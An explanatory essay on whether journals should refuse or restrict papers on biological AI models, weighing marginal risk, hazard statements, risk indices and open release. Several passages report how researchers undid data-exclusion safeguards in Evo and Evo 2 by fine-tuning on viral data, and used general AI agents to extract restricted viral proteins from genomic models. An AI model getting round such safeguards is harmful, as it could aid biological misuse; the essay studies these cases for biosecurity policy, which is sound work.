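# Should Scientific Publishers Act as Gatekeepers for Dangerous AI Models?

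## What publishers control when an AI model is released, and the argument for refusing

Publisher gatekeeping is when a scientific journal refuses to publish a paper, or sets conditions on publication, because the work could cause harm. Journals have long had to consider this for laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The newer dispute is about biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules or systems. Researchers use them to look for drugs and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help a person make a virus or a toxin more dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) found no legally binding rule requiring developers to reduce that risk. Most of the developers work at universities and write papers about their models, so a journal editor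 can be the first outsider with any power to object.

On 3 and 4 April 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine brought together 250 people from government, industry, universities and scientific publishing to discuss how researchers should share computational work in biology. The proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), record the opinions of individual speakers, which the Academies do not endorse.

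Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that journals can and should be gatekeepers for information that should not circulate widely. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, an early member of the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, called the publication stage "way too late" to stop such work. Sever partly agreed, since he also wanted risk analysis to begin long before anyone submits a paper.

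### What comes out with a model

Biological AI models learn from sequences, structures, images or measurements of what a molecule does, whereas chatbots learn mostly from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists tasks these models perform, including predicting molecular properties, evaluating mutations and generating proteins, genes or longer stretches of genome.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is one of the largest. Its developers trained it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The scientific paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, reports that the model predicts the effects of genetic variants, including those in a gene linked to breast cancer, and generates new sequences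 at the scale of whole genomes.

A release can contain a paper, the code that runs the model (inference code), the code that trained it, the training data and the weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make the model work, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Developers may publish any of these without the others. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counted what developers shared for 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found most of these models by searching for papers.

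| What developers share | What it lets an outsider do | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Run the model, given the weights | about 58% |
| Training data | Rebuild the model, given the training code, or train a different one | 46% |
| Training code | Rebuild or adapt the model, given suitable data | 28% |
| Weights | Run and alter the model without training it again | 23% |
| Access only through a programming interface | Send queries while the developer keeps the weights | 3.8% |

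Most of these models did not come with downloadable weights, but someone with the training code and data can still rebuild a model. Epoch AI could estimate the computing involved for only a few of them, and it ranged from about a day on a single graphics chip to a training run costing millions of dollars. Withholding only the weights of a small model may therefore do little to stop others from obtaining it.

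### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer who keeps the weights and answers queries through a website can screen those queries, watch for misuse and close the service. Publishing the weights gives up these controls. Hanke and colleagues describe open weights as "irrevocably distributed", meaning that the developer can't add safeguards later or see what people do with the model.

Safeguards put in place before release may not last either. Some developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Epoch AI notes that a user can recover a missing ability this way. Fine-tuning is also ordinary scientific practice. Developers made 253 of the 1,196 models by fine-tuning an existing one, and 58 of those descend from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.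 A recall of ESM-2 would have to cover all 58 of those models and every private copy.

Papers and datasets are not much easier to withdraw. Steinn Sigurðsson represented arXiv, a server for preprints (manuscripts posted publicly before peer review), at the National Academies workshop. "The content is forever," he said, and taking a paper down can draw attention to whatever was wrong with it. Since nobody can recall the data behind retracted studies, Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository, suggested attaching a notice that would at least warn an informed reader.

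One participant said that people can always revisit a decision to withhold something but can never reverse an open release. The timing of any check therefore matters a great deal.

### Two routes to the public

Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that papers and models reach the public by two routes.

In journal publishing, authors send a manuscript to a publisher, whose editors screen it and pass it to peer reviewers before publication. Authors typically release the model with the article. If an editor raises a concern during review, the weights are probably still private, so the publisher can negotiate over their release.

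On the open route, the authors post a preprint after a brief screening, and review follows later. The authors and developers set the pace. They may release the model before they submit anything, with the preprint, or at any point afterwards, and they can put the weights, code and data on almost any platform. (Gitter added that some developers skip papers altogether and post their models on a blog or website.)

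According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the preprint and the fully open model came out in February 2025, and Nature published the paper about a year later. If Nature's editors had rejected the paper instead, that would not have removed any existing copies of the model.

A journal's own rules can also cause a model's code to become public, since publishers typically expect authors to share code and data. An editor can respond to a dangerous model by waiving that requirement. Valda Vinson of the journal Science told the National Academies workshop that editors usually handle exceptions on biosecurity grounds individually.

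### Four forms of gatekeeping

The mildest form of gatekeeping is to require a hazard statement at submission, in which authors explain how their model could be misused and what they did about it. The statement gives editors information but does not by itself keep anything from readers.

A journal can also send a manuscript for special review. Some journals have a dual-use review committee of editors or outside advisers, who examine manuscripts flagged for possible misuse. The committee is named after dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. Special review often ends in ordinary publication. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled that an editor at Nature weighed the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided not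 to limit it.

An editor can go further by setting conditions. Oye's other example was Barbara Jasny, then an editor at Science, who received a paper on gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population. She had no specific policy to follow, so she consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and chose to limit what the journal printed. With an AI model, an editor can set conditions on access as well as on text. For example, the editor can ask for managed access, a compromise in which the developers share the model, code or data only with users they have checked, or only through a controlled service.

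The fourth form is to refuse the paper.

### Refusing a paper and preventing a release

An editor can keep a paper out of one journal but cannot prevent the model's release. Participants at the National Academies workshop observed that a journal can do little beyond accepting or rejecting a manuscript, and that rejection by one journal does not stop another from publishing it. Authors can submit to one journal after another until one accepts, a practice known as venue shopping. They can also upload the model's weights the same day the paper is rejected.

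A refusal prevents a release only if the model is still private and the authors then keep it private. They might do so because they accept the editor's reasons, or because they want to publish in a good journal enough to change their plans.

A paper can also be published without its model. Epoch AI has a category for models that are described in a publication but that nobody outside can use. An editor worried about the weights could publish the article and ask the authors to withhold them. That may not be enough if readers could use the article as a set of instructions, which is why Hanke and colleagues list omitting methodological detail as a possible safeguard.

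### The argument in six premises

The argument for refusal depends on six premises. If all of them are true, journals should refuse, or at least restrict, papers on the most dangerous models.

1. Some biological AI models add serious risk when released. The important word is "add". Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, hold that any assessment has to ask how far a model raises the danger beyond what existing technology, such as internet search, already allows. They would look first at harms on the scale of a pandemic. Hanke and colleagues accept that most models so far pose no substantial risk, so the premise is about a minority. If that minority turned out to be empty, gatekeeping would burden authors and protect nobody.

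2. The hazard can be made visible at submission. The manuscript, together with whatever else the journal asks for, has to contain the warning signs: what the model is for, what data went into it, how it did on tests. Developers build some models for one stated purpose, such as predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity, and there an editor can start from the stated purpose. With broad generative models, several speakers at the National Academies workshop thought that the risks may not be immediately apparent. If the signs are missing, the journal has nothing to act on unless it orders tests of its own.

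3. Editors and reviewers can judge it. Noticing that a model was trained on viral data is one thing. Estimating how much it would help a wrongdoer, and setting that against its use in medicine, takes other knowledge. Editors without that knowledge would refuse harmless papers and let dangerous ones through. The decision would then belong with people who have the expertise, and journals would merely carry it out.

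4. The gain in safety outweighs the loss to open science. Other scientists check published models, reuse them and build on them, including for vaccines and treatments. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 influenza now circulating in birds and cows partly because research on it has been so hard to do. If losses of that sort are the larger ones, a journal does net harm even when it correctly identifies a risky model and refuses the paper. A hazard statement might still be worth having, since it costs readers nothing.

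5. Refusal keeps the model, or its most useful parts, out of circulation. Those parts are the weights above all, and after them the training code and data from which someone could rebuild the model. If the authors release them anyway, the journal has lost a paper and the public is no safer. A defender of refusal could fall back on deterrence, and say that researchers who expect a rejection will choose less dangerous projects. That is a different argument and would need its own evidence.

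6. No earlier checkpoint does the job better. The alternative is upstream review, in which a funder, an institution or the developer reviews the risk before anyone submits a manuscript. Hanke and colleagues want this to happen before training starts. Dangerous data is easy to leave out at that stage, and they consider early requirements fairer to developers than strong demands at publication. If they are right, journals should perhaps do no more than confirm that somebody carried out such a review. This premise can fail without sinking the whole case, because a late check may catch what an early one missed. Imperiale made a similar point with the image of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

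Milder forms of gatekeeping depend on fewer premises. Requiring a hazard statement assumes only that some models are risky and that their authors can explain how, and the statement can be useful even if the authors have already released the model. Special review also requires competent reviewers. Conditions on access and outright refusal depend on premise 5 as well, since neither protects anyone if what the journal withholds becomes available anyway.

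## Which AI models might be too dangerous to publish

The first premise is about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds. A model that designs toxic proteins adds little risk if several free programs already design them equally well. A fairly modest model could add a lot if it supplied the one step that nobody had managed before.

Marginal risk also depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that someone working alone mostly gains information and still lacks the skill to carry out the work. A well-equipped state laboratory gains less in relative terms but could do more harm with a small improvement. Biological AI models mostly help trained people, since running one takes skill and making what it designs takes more.

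### Where researchers would draw the line

Pannu and colleagues based their criteria on a 2024 US government policy for laboratory research. The policy lists experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment, and they matched each outcome with things an AI model might do to bring it about. The broader of the policy's two categories, dual-use research of concern, has nine outcomes: a pathogen that spreads more easily, causes worse disease, lasts longer in the environment or infects new hosts; a stronger or new toxin; a pathogen or toxin that escapes detection, treatment or existing immunity; and a population that has become more susceptible. The other category covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including eradicated pathogens that have been re-created.

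They put the pandemic category first because a transmissible pathogen keeps spreading, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. They also want evaluators to assess abilities rather than work from a list of named pathogens, because biologists can now move traits from one organism to another and a list gives false comfort about anything not on it.

By their count, only one of the AI capabilities they gave as examples had been fully achieved and validated by May 2025: the design of viral variants that escape immunity. Work on more toxic molecules had been only computational.

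An editor could use the list to decide which abilities to ask about, but not to decide what level of an ability is too dangerous. Pannu and colleagues think somebody should set those thresholds in advance, and they leave that to governments and developers.

In August 2024 several of the same researchers had proposed that governments enforce a different rule, based on what goes into a model. *AI and biosecurity*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposes requiring an independent evaluation before release for models developed with both very large amounts of biological data and very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It proposes the same for models that need less computing but learn from especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. The rules would not cover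 any other models, and officials would start from a presumption of openness even for those covered.

This line is easier to apply. Developers know how much computing they used and which data, and nobody has to test the model to find out. But computing may be a poor guide to danger in biology. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats the strength of the connection as an open question. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, add that smaller models sometimes match larger ones, and that a developer can escape the definition of a biological model by changing the proportion of biological data in the training set. The number itself is also hard to choose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower, and developers have since built genomic models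 above it. (The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.)

Sensitive data looks like a more useful criterion. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that without good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, models may struggle with the most worrying tasks, such as increasing a virus's transmission. A manuscript that describes training on such data is therefore a warning sign. However, it is difficult to agree on which data count. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in the journal Science to limit public access to a narrow band of new pathogen data, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, said no expert-backed framework clearly identifies which datasets pose a meaningful risk.

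### What surveys of existing tools found

RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have built an index of the risks from AI-enabled biological tools, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The team searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and predicting a pathogen's properties, and found 1,131 in 76 countries. It then picked 57 advanced tools for closer assessment and gave each a score that combined its capabilities for misuse with its maturity and availability.

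RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they need case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

Nearly a quarter is a high proportion, but the team chose these tools because they were near the frontier, so the rate among ordinary submissions must be much lower. The score also includes availability, which is what an editor has to decide for an unpublished model, so a Red rating doesn't mean that a journal should have refused the paper.

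Eight of the 13 Red tools were already fully open source. The index also showed no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers do not seem to have restricted access to the riskier tools more than to the others.

Outsiders can't check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which 57 tools the team assessed. Withholding the list is probably sensible, since publishing the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them, but it leaves editors with nothing to compare a new submission against. RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. The observatory is to include a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics its developers enter. RAND warns that the estimate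 will not be a safety certificate.

In Epoch AI's *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusal of harmful requests and access controls as safeguards. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more of them.

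Going by this figure, few developers seem to put misuse controls on a model before releasing it, so a journal that asked about misuse would often be asking authors to do something new. The figure does not mean that 97% of models are unsafe, because many of them have no ability that needs guarding.

### The case that the danger is small

Peppin and colleagues, who work at universities, research institutes and AI companies, looked for evidence that AI had increased biological risk and found very little. One early study reported that chatbots could help students plan an attack, but it didn't compare this help with what the students could have found on the internet. Researchers at RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison in separate studies, with 45 and 100 participants respectively, and found no statistically significant difference.

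Peppin and colleagues found little to review on biological AI models and knew of no case in which anyone had used one to cause real harm. They also doubted that the tools were good enough to do so. Even AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, gives results that work less well in drug design than structures measured by experiment. They expected progress to be uneven because useful biological data are expensive and often proprietary. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. They advised paying more attention to models made for biology and less to general chatbots, which is one reason to look at the papers that journals receive.

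Parts of their review have become outdated since December 2024. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. This is still far from designing a human pathogen, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which appeared in September 2026, found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new one and then shown that it worked.

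Much of the sceptical case rests on the difficulty of turning a computer design into a working agent. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, from June 2026, summarises a Nature feature on how scientists disagree about limits. (Rosetta Commons is a community of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, so its members have a stake in the answer.) According to a National Academies report it cites, pathogens are still physically difficult to produce and test, and scientists have little good data linking genetic sequences to traits such as virulence. When researchers made proteins they had redesigned to get past DNA screening, the simple ones often still worked but the enzymes failed.

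The most direct test of the laboratory barrier is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with minimal biology experience laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Some could use AI chatbots, while a control group had only the internet. Four chatbot users completed the core tasks, compared with five people in the control group, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the chatbots often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. The chatbot users did make modestly more progress on the intermediate steps.

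The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a beginner into a virologist. It is much weaker evidence about premise 1, because Hong and colleagues did not test biological AI models, and the people most likely to misuse one would have more training than these participants. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

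In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, expert virologists averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. AI seems to help a lot with the digital part of the work but, so far, not much with the physical part. If so, most of the protection comes from the difficulty of laboratory work, which is least effective against people who are already skilled at it.

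Defenders of openness also cite the tools' public health benefits. According to Rosetta Commons, many scientists argue that biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same software can design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which mutations would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Predicting immune escape is also one of the functions that put tools in the Red group, so an editor can't assume that a Red capability has no good use.

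But even if biological AI is beneficial as a whole, a particular model might not be. Defenders have to make a vaccine, test it and get it to millions of people, which takes far longer than designing it, so a model that is useful to both sides could still favour the attacker. The developers could give such a model to vaccine researchers without publishing the weights. But some of the scientists in the Nature feature worry that badly designed safeguards would hurt researchers in poorer institutions most, since they rely on open software.

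Neither side has much direct evidence. Pannu and colleagues noted in 2025 that no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Researchers have since developed several benchmarks, but the decisive test of a design for a worse pathogen is to make it, which would be dangerous. Evaluators have to rely on harmless stand-ins, so the lack of proof that these models are dangerous is only weak evidence that they are safe.

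### A model that is harmless alone

Suppose a journal receives a paper on a model that scores how likely a protein is to be stable but can't design anything. Someone then connects it to another model that proposes new proteins, and to an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out using other software. The agent can propose, score and revise proteins without a person at each step. The stability model is now part of a design system, although neither the model nor the paper has changed.

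Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects this way of working to become normal. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says that in the near future biologists will put their questions to agents, which will use a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Zakaria thinks connecting a tool to general-purpose AI fundamentally changes the tool's risk. There is early evidence of this. Rosetta Commons reports that researchers have used general AI agents to get restricted viral proteins out of specialised genomic models.

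Editors can judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning what the combined system could do with this model that it could not do with one already available. If they counted every possible combination instead, almost any useful tool would look dangerous, and they would have no way to choose between submissions. A new stability predictor would probably add almost nothing, because there are many others. The first reliable predictor of how well a virus spreads between people would add much more, even though it too only produces scores.

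A paper describing the assembled system therefore often deserves more attention from publishers than a paper on one of its parts. Focusing on the assembled system works only while assembling it takes enough effort to be worth a paper. If an agent can connect the parts by itself, publishers won't see the dangerous step.

### A model that becomes risky later

Evo's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) out of its training data, then published the model's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues recount that, within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses came from a benign family, and nobody was harmed. Researchers got around a similar safeguard in Evo's successor, Evo 2, by fine-tuning it on data from 110 harmful viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants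 of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

An editor who had approved the original Evo paper because of the missing data would have judged the submitted model correctly but been wrong about what people could do with it a month later.

Better testing would catch some of this. Evaluators can fine-tune a model before release, as an attacker might, and measure what it can then do. But they can use only the data and methods available at the time, and a new dataset or cheaper laboratory automation could make a model riskier after it has passed every test. Experts also struggle to predict such changes. "We're constantly surprised," Pannu said of AI capabilities in the Newsmax report.

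The possibility of later misuse can't by itself justify refusing a paper, since it applies to nearly every open model with some biological ability. An editor would need a more specific reason, for example that a dataset that would make the model dangerous already exists or will soon be released. In that case, controlling the dataset may work better than refusing the paper, because it also limits what people can do with models that are already public. The researchers who wrote in Science want governments to control such datasets.

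Marginal risk can also fall over time. Once other developers release equally capable models, withholding one achieves little. If a journal asks authors to keep their weights private, it makes sense to agree on a date to review the decision.

### How many submissions a gatekeeper would need to stop

The 13 Red tools in the risk index are about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, and Red and Amber tools together are about 2.5%. The true share could be higher, because the team assessed only 57 tools closely and may have missed other Red or Amber ones. It could also be lower, because the team searched categories that it had chosen with biosecurity in mind, while journals receive papers on all kinds of biological models. At these rates, the 1,196 models that Epoch AI counted from September 2024 onwards would include roughly 12 Red models, or roughly 30 including Amber ones, spread over many journals.

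Those papers deserve a closer look, but an editor would need to refuse or restrict only some of them. Some of the models would turn out to do nothing that an open tool doesn't already do, and others would be too weak to matter. The strongest candidates for refusal or restriction would be models with a new and tested ability in the pandemic category, or models trained on sensitive data that outsiders can't get. These are probably well under 1% of submissions on biological AI models, perhaps a handful a year across all journals. For most of them, it might be enough to publish the paper and withhold the weights.

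## Hazard statements written by authors

An editor can restrict the few dangerous models only if someone first identifies them among the harmless ones. Premise 2 is that this can be done from what authors submit. Journals can easily get more information by asking authors for a hazard statement. Publishers already ask similar questions about laboratory research. In September 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) met with publishers and editors and discussed existing practices, including author declarations, according to its *Governance of dual-use research*.

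### Ticks, accounts and test results

At minimum, a journal can ask for a tick-box declaration, in which authors answer yes or no to a question such as whether their work raises dual-use concerns. An editor can compare the answer with the abstract and ask for proof of any institutional review the authors claim to have had. The authors have also put their names to the answer, which matters if it turns out to be false. But the editor can't tell from the form whether they thought about misuse for a week or ticked the box without reading the question.

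A free-text account gives the editor some reasoning to check against the manuscript. If the methods section lists viral sequences in the training data but the account never mentions viruses, the editor can ask why. The editor still can't tell from the account whether the model would be good at the misuse the authors describe.

A hazard statement gives direct evidence about marginal risk only if the authors report tests. They would explain what they asked the model to do, how well it did, and how this compares with tools that people already have. A reviewer can then criticise the method or the choice of comparison and, with access to the model, repeat the test. This kind of statement takes much more work than others because the authors need computing time, some knowledge of biosecurity, and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

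Some developers already publish statements voluntarily. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects 10 to 20 examples from biological design tools and AI models, and sorts them by what the developers did, from acknowledging that a risk exists to publishing test results. For AlphaFold 3, it lists four actions by the developers: acknowledging the risk, bringing in experts, evaluating the model for dual-use risk and consulting the research community. The developers say they engaged more than 50 specialists. The repository lists no published tests or results for AlphaFold 3, so an editor with only that information would know that an evaluation took place but not what it found.

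Authors can also put a hazard assessment in the paper's supplement. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* describes Coscientist, an AI system that plans and carries out chemistry experiments. The paper's supplementary information includes a brief dual-use study. A journal could ask for something similar without creating a new type of article.

### A company that had never considered misuse

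Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, had spent years building models to predict toxicity so that they could avoid toxic molecules when developing drugs. Then the organisers of a security conference invited them to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his co-workers changed one of their models to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

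Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but not that the particular molecules were toxic. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about chemical weapons.

One group of researchers had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola without considering that someone could misuse their models. "We are not trained to consider it," they wrote, in a passage quoted in *When All Research Is Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology. They added that machine-learning research did not require it either, and that they knew of no recent papers on similar models that discussed dual use. If a journal had asked them about misuse when they submitted an earlier paper, they would have faced the question before a conference invitation raised it.

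The experiment also suggests that a first test can take little money or time. The researchers used a model and a computer they already had, and the run took less than a working day. It showed the model's developers that they had a problem, though such a test would not be enough to establish how dangerous a model is.

They were probably not unusual. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) reported that most scientists had little awareness of biosecurity issues. Sam Weiss Evans, who wrote the article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that better training and oversight alone would not fix this, because scientists also get no reward for thinking about the consequences of their work. He wants scientists to be alerted to those consequences at the start of the design process. A journal's question at submission comes much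 later, although authors who know it is coming may start thinking earlier.

In their original article, the researchers recommended more ethical training for students and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. They also suggested letting people use models through a controlled interface, with the code and data available on request. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject in the same journal four months later in *A teachable moment for dual-use*.

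### What happened when journals asked

The nearest existing model for a hazard statement is a question in the Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR) framework, a set of minimum reporting standards for life-science papers. Authors answer it in a free-text box, where they disclose any oversight of dual-use research of concern. Editors from several large publishers developed MDAR with other specialists, mainly to make experiments easier to repeat.

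*The MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) Framework for transparent reporting* (Macleod, Collings and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the MDAR checklist at 13 journals and publishing platforms. Editorial teams used it to assess 289 manuscripts. Checking all 42 items took them 24 minutes on average, with a median of 15 minutes, so a question or two about misuse would add little to an editor's work. Among those who replied to the survey, 80% of 211 authors and 84% of 33 editorial staff found the checklist very or somewhat helpful.

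Two assessors independently checked 89 of the manuscripts, and on a few items they agreed no more often than chance would predict. One of these was the details of ethical approval, probably the closest comparison to dual-use oversight. If trained staff can't agree on whether authors have properly reported an ethics approval, they will find it harder to agree on whether an account of possible misuse is adequate. Macleod and colleagues rewrote the unclear items and suggested that journals give those items special attention when training staff. They report no separate result for the dual-use question.

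Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, criticised that question. They thought a free-text box lacked the structure to show how the risk was assessed and left the whole burden on authors at publication. They also pointed out that biological AI models can produce new proteins and sequences outside the existing rules, which mostly cover particular pathogens and agents.

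This last problem is serious for an AI paper, because the developers of a protein-design model may never have handled a pathogen or needed a committee's approval. They could honestly answer "not applicable" to a question about dual-use oversight. A journal would do better to ask what the model can do, using a list of abilities like the one Pannu and colleagues drew up.

Asking a good question may still not be enough. The ARRIVE guidelines set out what authors should report about animal experiments. In a randomised trial, authors who received an editorial request to complete the ARRIVE checklist complied with the guidelines no better than those who did not, according to *Recommendations for robust and reproducible preclinical research in personalised medicine*. One possible reason is that authors have to plan for these requirements when they design an experiment, and by the time they submit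 a paper it is too late.

The same would apply to tests for misuse, though less strictly. An animal experiment is over by the time an editor sees the paper, but developers can still go back and test a model. They can't easily retrain a large model with a dangerous dataset left out.

Macleod and colleagues were more optimistic about checklists in general, and cited studies in which checklists improved reporting somewhat. How strictly a journal enforces a requirement seems to matter. *Building a synthesis-ready research ecosystem* notes that many journals have endorsed reporting guidelines, but editors need to do more during the editorial process.

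Chemistry has a longer tradition of warning readers. The American Chemical Society's journals tell authors to point out unexpected, new or significant hazards in the work they report. These warnings are mostly about accidents. A chemist who writes that a mixture may explode helps colleagues repeat the experiment safely, and so has good reason to be clear. Authors who describe deliberate misuse don't help colleagues in this way, and they may delay their own paper. The chemistry rule shows that hazard reporting can become a normal part of a scientific article, but authors may be less frank about misuse.

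In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider impact of their work, including harmful effects, and reviewers could refer papers for a separate ethics review. In 2021 the organisers moved the subject into a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility. Later versions included a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.

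The later question, about safeguards, suits a biology journal better than a general question about impact. Researchers who publish a faster training method, for example, can only speculate about its effects on society and are likely to write something vague. But they know whether they screened their users or withheld the weights, and an editor can check their answer.

### A weak statement and a strong one

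Suppose a university laboratory submits a paper on Hasp, a fictional model that designs small proteins to attach to a chosen target, with the aim of finding new treatments. Hanke and colleagues give a real example of why such a model might worry an editor: a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone improve how a virus attaches to human cells. Here are two hazard statements the laboratory might write.

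| What the editor needs to know | Weak statement | Strong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse | "Like any technology, Hasp could be misused." | "Someone could use Hasp to help a virus attach to human cells." |
| Training data | "We used public data." | "We used public protein structures, but removed those from viruses that infect humans." |
| Tests | "We are not aware of any safety concerns." | "On harmless stand-in tasks, Hasp did about as well as two open tools. After we fine-tuned it on proteins from a harmless virus, it did clearly better than both." |
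| Outside advice | "We followed all relevant rules." | "Two virologists from other universities reviewed our test plan." |
| Release | "We will share the code and weights on publication." | "We will offer Hasp through a website that screens requests. We have not released the weights." |
| What remains unknown | (nothing) | "We have not tested Hasp in combination with an AI agent." |

Even if every line of the weak statement were true, an editor would learn little from it and could only let the paper pass unchecked or investigate from scratch.

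The most useful line in the strong statement is the result after fine-tuning. It suggests that if the weights became public, removing the viral data would not protect anyone for long, and Hasp would add to what open tools can already do. The editor could ask a reviewer to check this result and, if the reviewer confirms it, publish the article while the authors keep the weights private. The editor should also ask about the training code, which the authors don't mention, because withholding the weights alone may not be enough.

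This example is easier than many real ones because Hasp does only one thing, so the authors could think of an obvious misuse and design a test for it. With a large genomic model that generates many kinds of sequence, they would have to choose from many possible tests and might miss the dangerous ability. Premise 2 therefore looks fairly sound for narrow models if the authors run tests, and weaker for broad ones. A tick-box declaration does little to support it in either case.

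Asking every author for the strong statement would be wasteful. A model that counts cells in microscope images, for example, doesn't need two virologists to assess it. In the MDAR trial, only 15 of the 42 items were relevant to more than half of the manuscripts, and participants often suggested a nested checklist so that authors could skip whatever did not apply. A journal could nest its hazard questions in the same way. All authors would answer a few short questions about what their model does and what data it was trained on, certain answers would prompt a free-text account, and only models with a worrying ability would need tests. If the risk index from the previous section is a fair guide, roughly 1 in 40 biological AI models would need those tests.

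### Can authors judge their own work?

Authors want to publish, and many know little about biosecurity, so there are good reasons to doubt their hazard assessments. Even well-informed authors can be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the creators of Evo openly discussed how their model could contribute to harmful synthetic microorganisms, and called for scientists, security experts and policymakers to work on preventing misuse. The creators also left out some viral data as a safeguard, but other scientists soon undid it.

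A journal can reduce this problem by asking authors which data they used, what they tested and what they plan to release, since they know these facts better than anybody. It probably shouldn't ask them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and can leave that decision to someone else. In Evo's case, an editor who read that the developers had removed some viral data could have asked whether they had tried putting it back.

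Editors could also compare the authors' answers with an independent screen. Sharma and colleagues tried one on 52,713 preprints posted to the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A search for worrying terms found 2,361. GPT-4.1, a language model, then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria, such as whether they contained information about making a pathogen more harmful. It flagged 232. If those 1,000 were typical of the 2,361, the screen would flag about 1% of all the preprints.

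A flag does not mean that a paper is dangerous. Many of the flagged papers may have good public health aims, and Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the results on a large scale. When they repeated the scoring, GPT-4.1's scores fell short of the usual consistency standard for reliable conclusions on every one of the 17 criteria. The scores would be a poor basis for refusing a paper, but they might be good enough for the simpler task of finding papers whose authors ticked "no" although the abstract suggests otherwise. The editor could then write to those authors, and a false alarm would take everyone a few minutes to clear up.

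The screen's search terms came from official lists and policies and covered agents, laboratory techniques and policy language. It could easily miss an AI paper whose abstract mentions none of these, such as one describing a general protein-design model. Neither the screen nor the statement would reliably catch authors who set out to deceive the journal. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, gives journals some power over authors who lie because it allows for correcting, retracting or removing published content, but other people may have the model by then.

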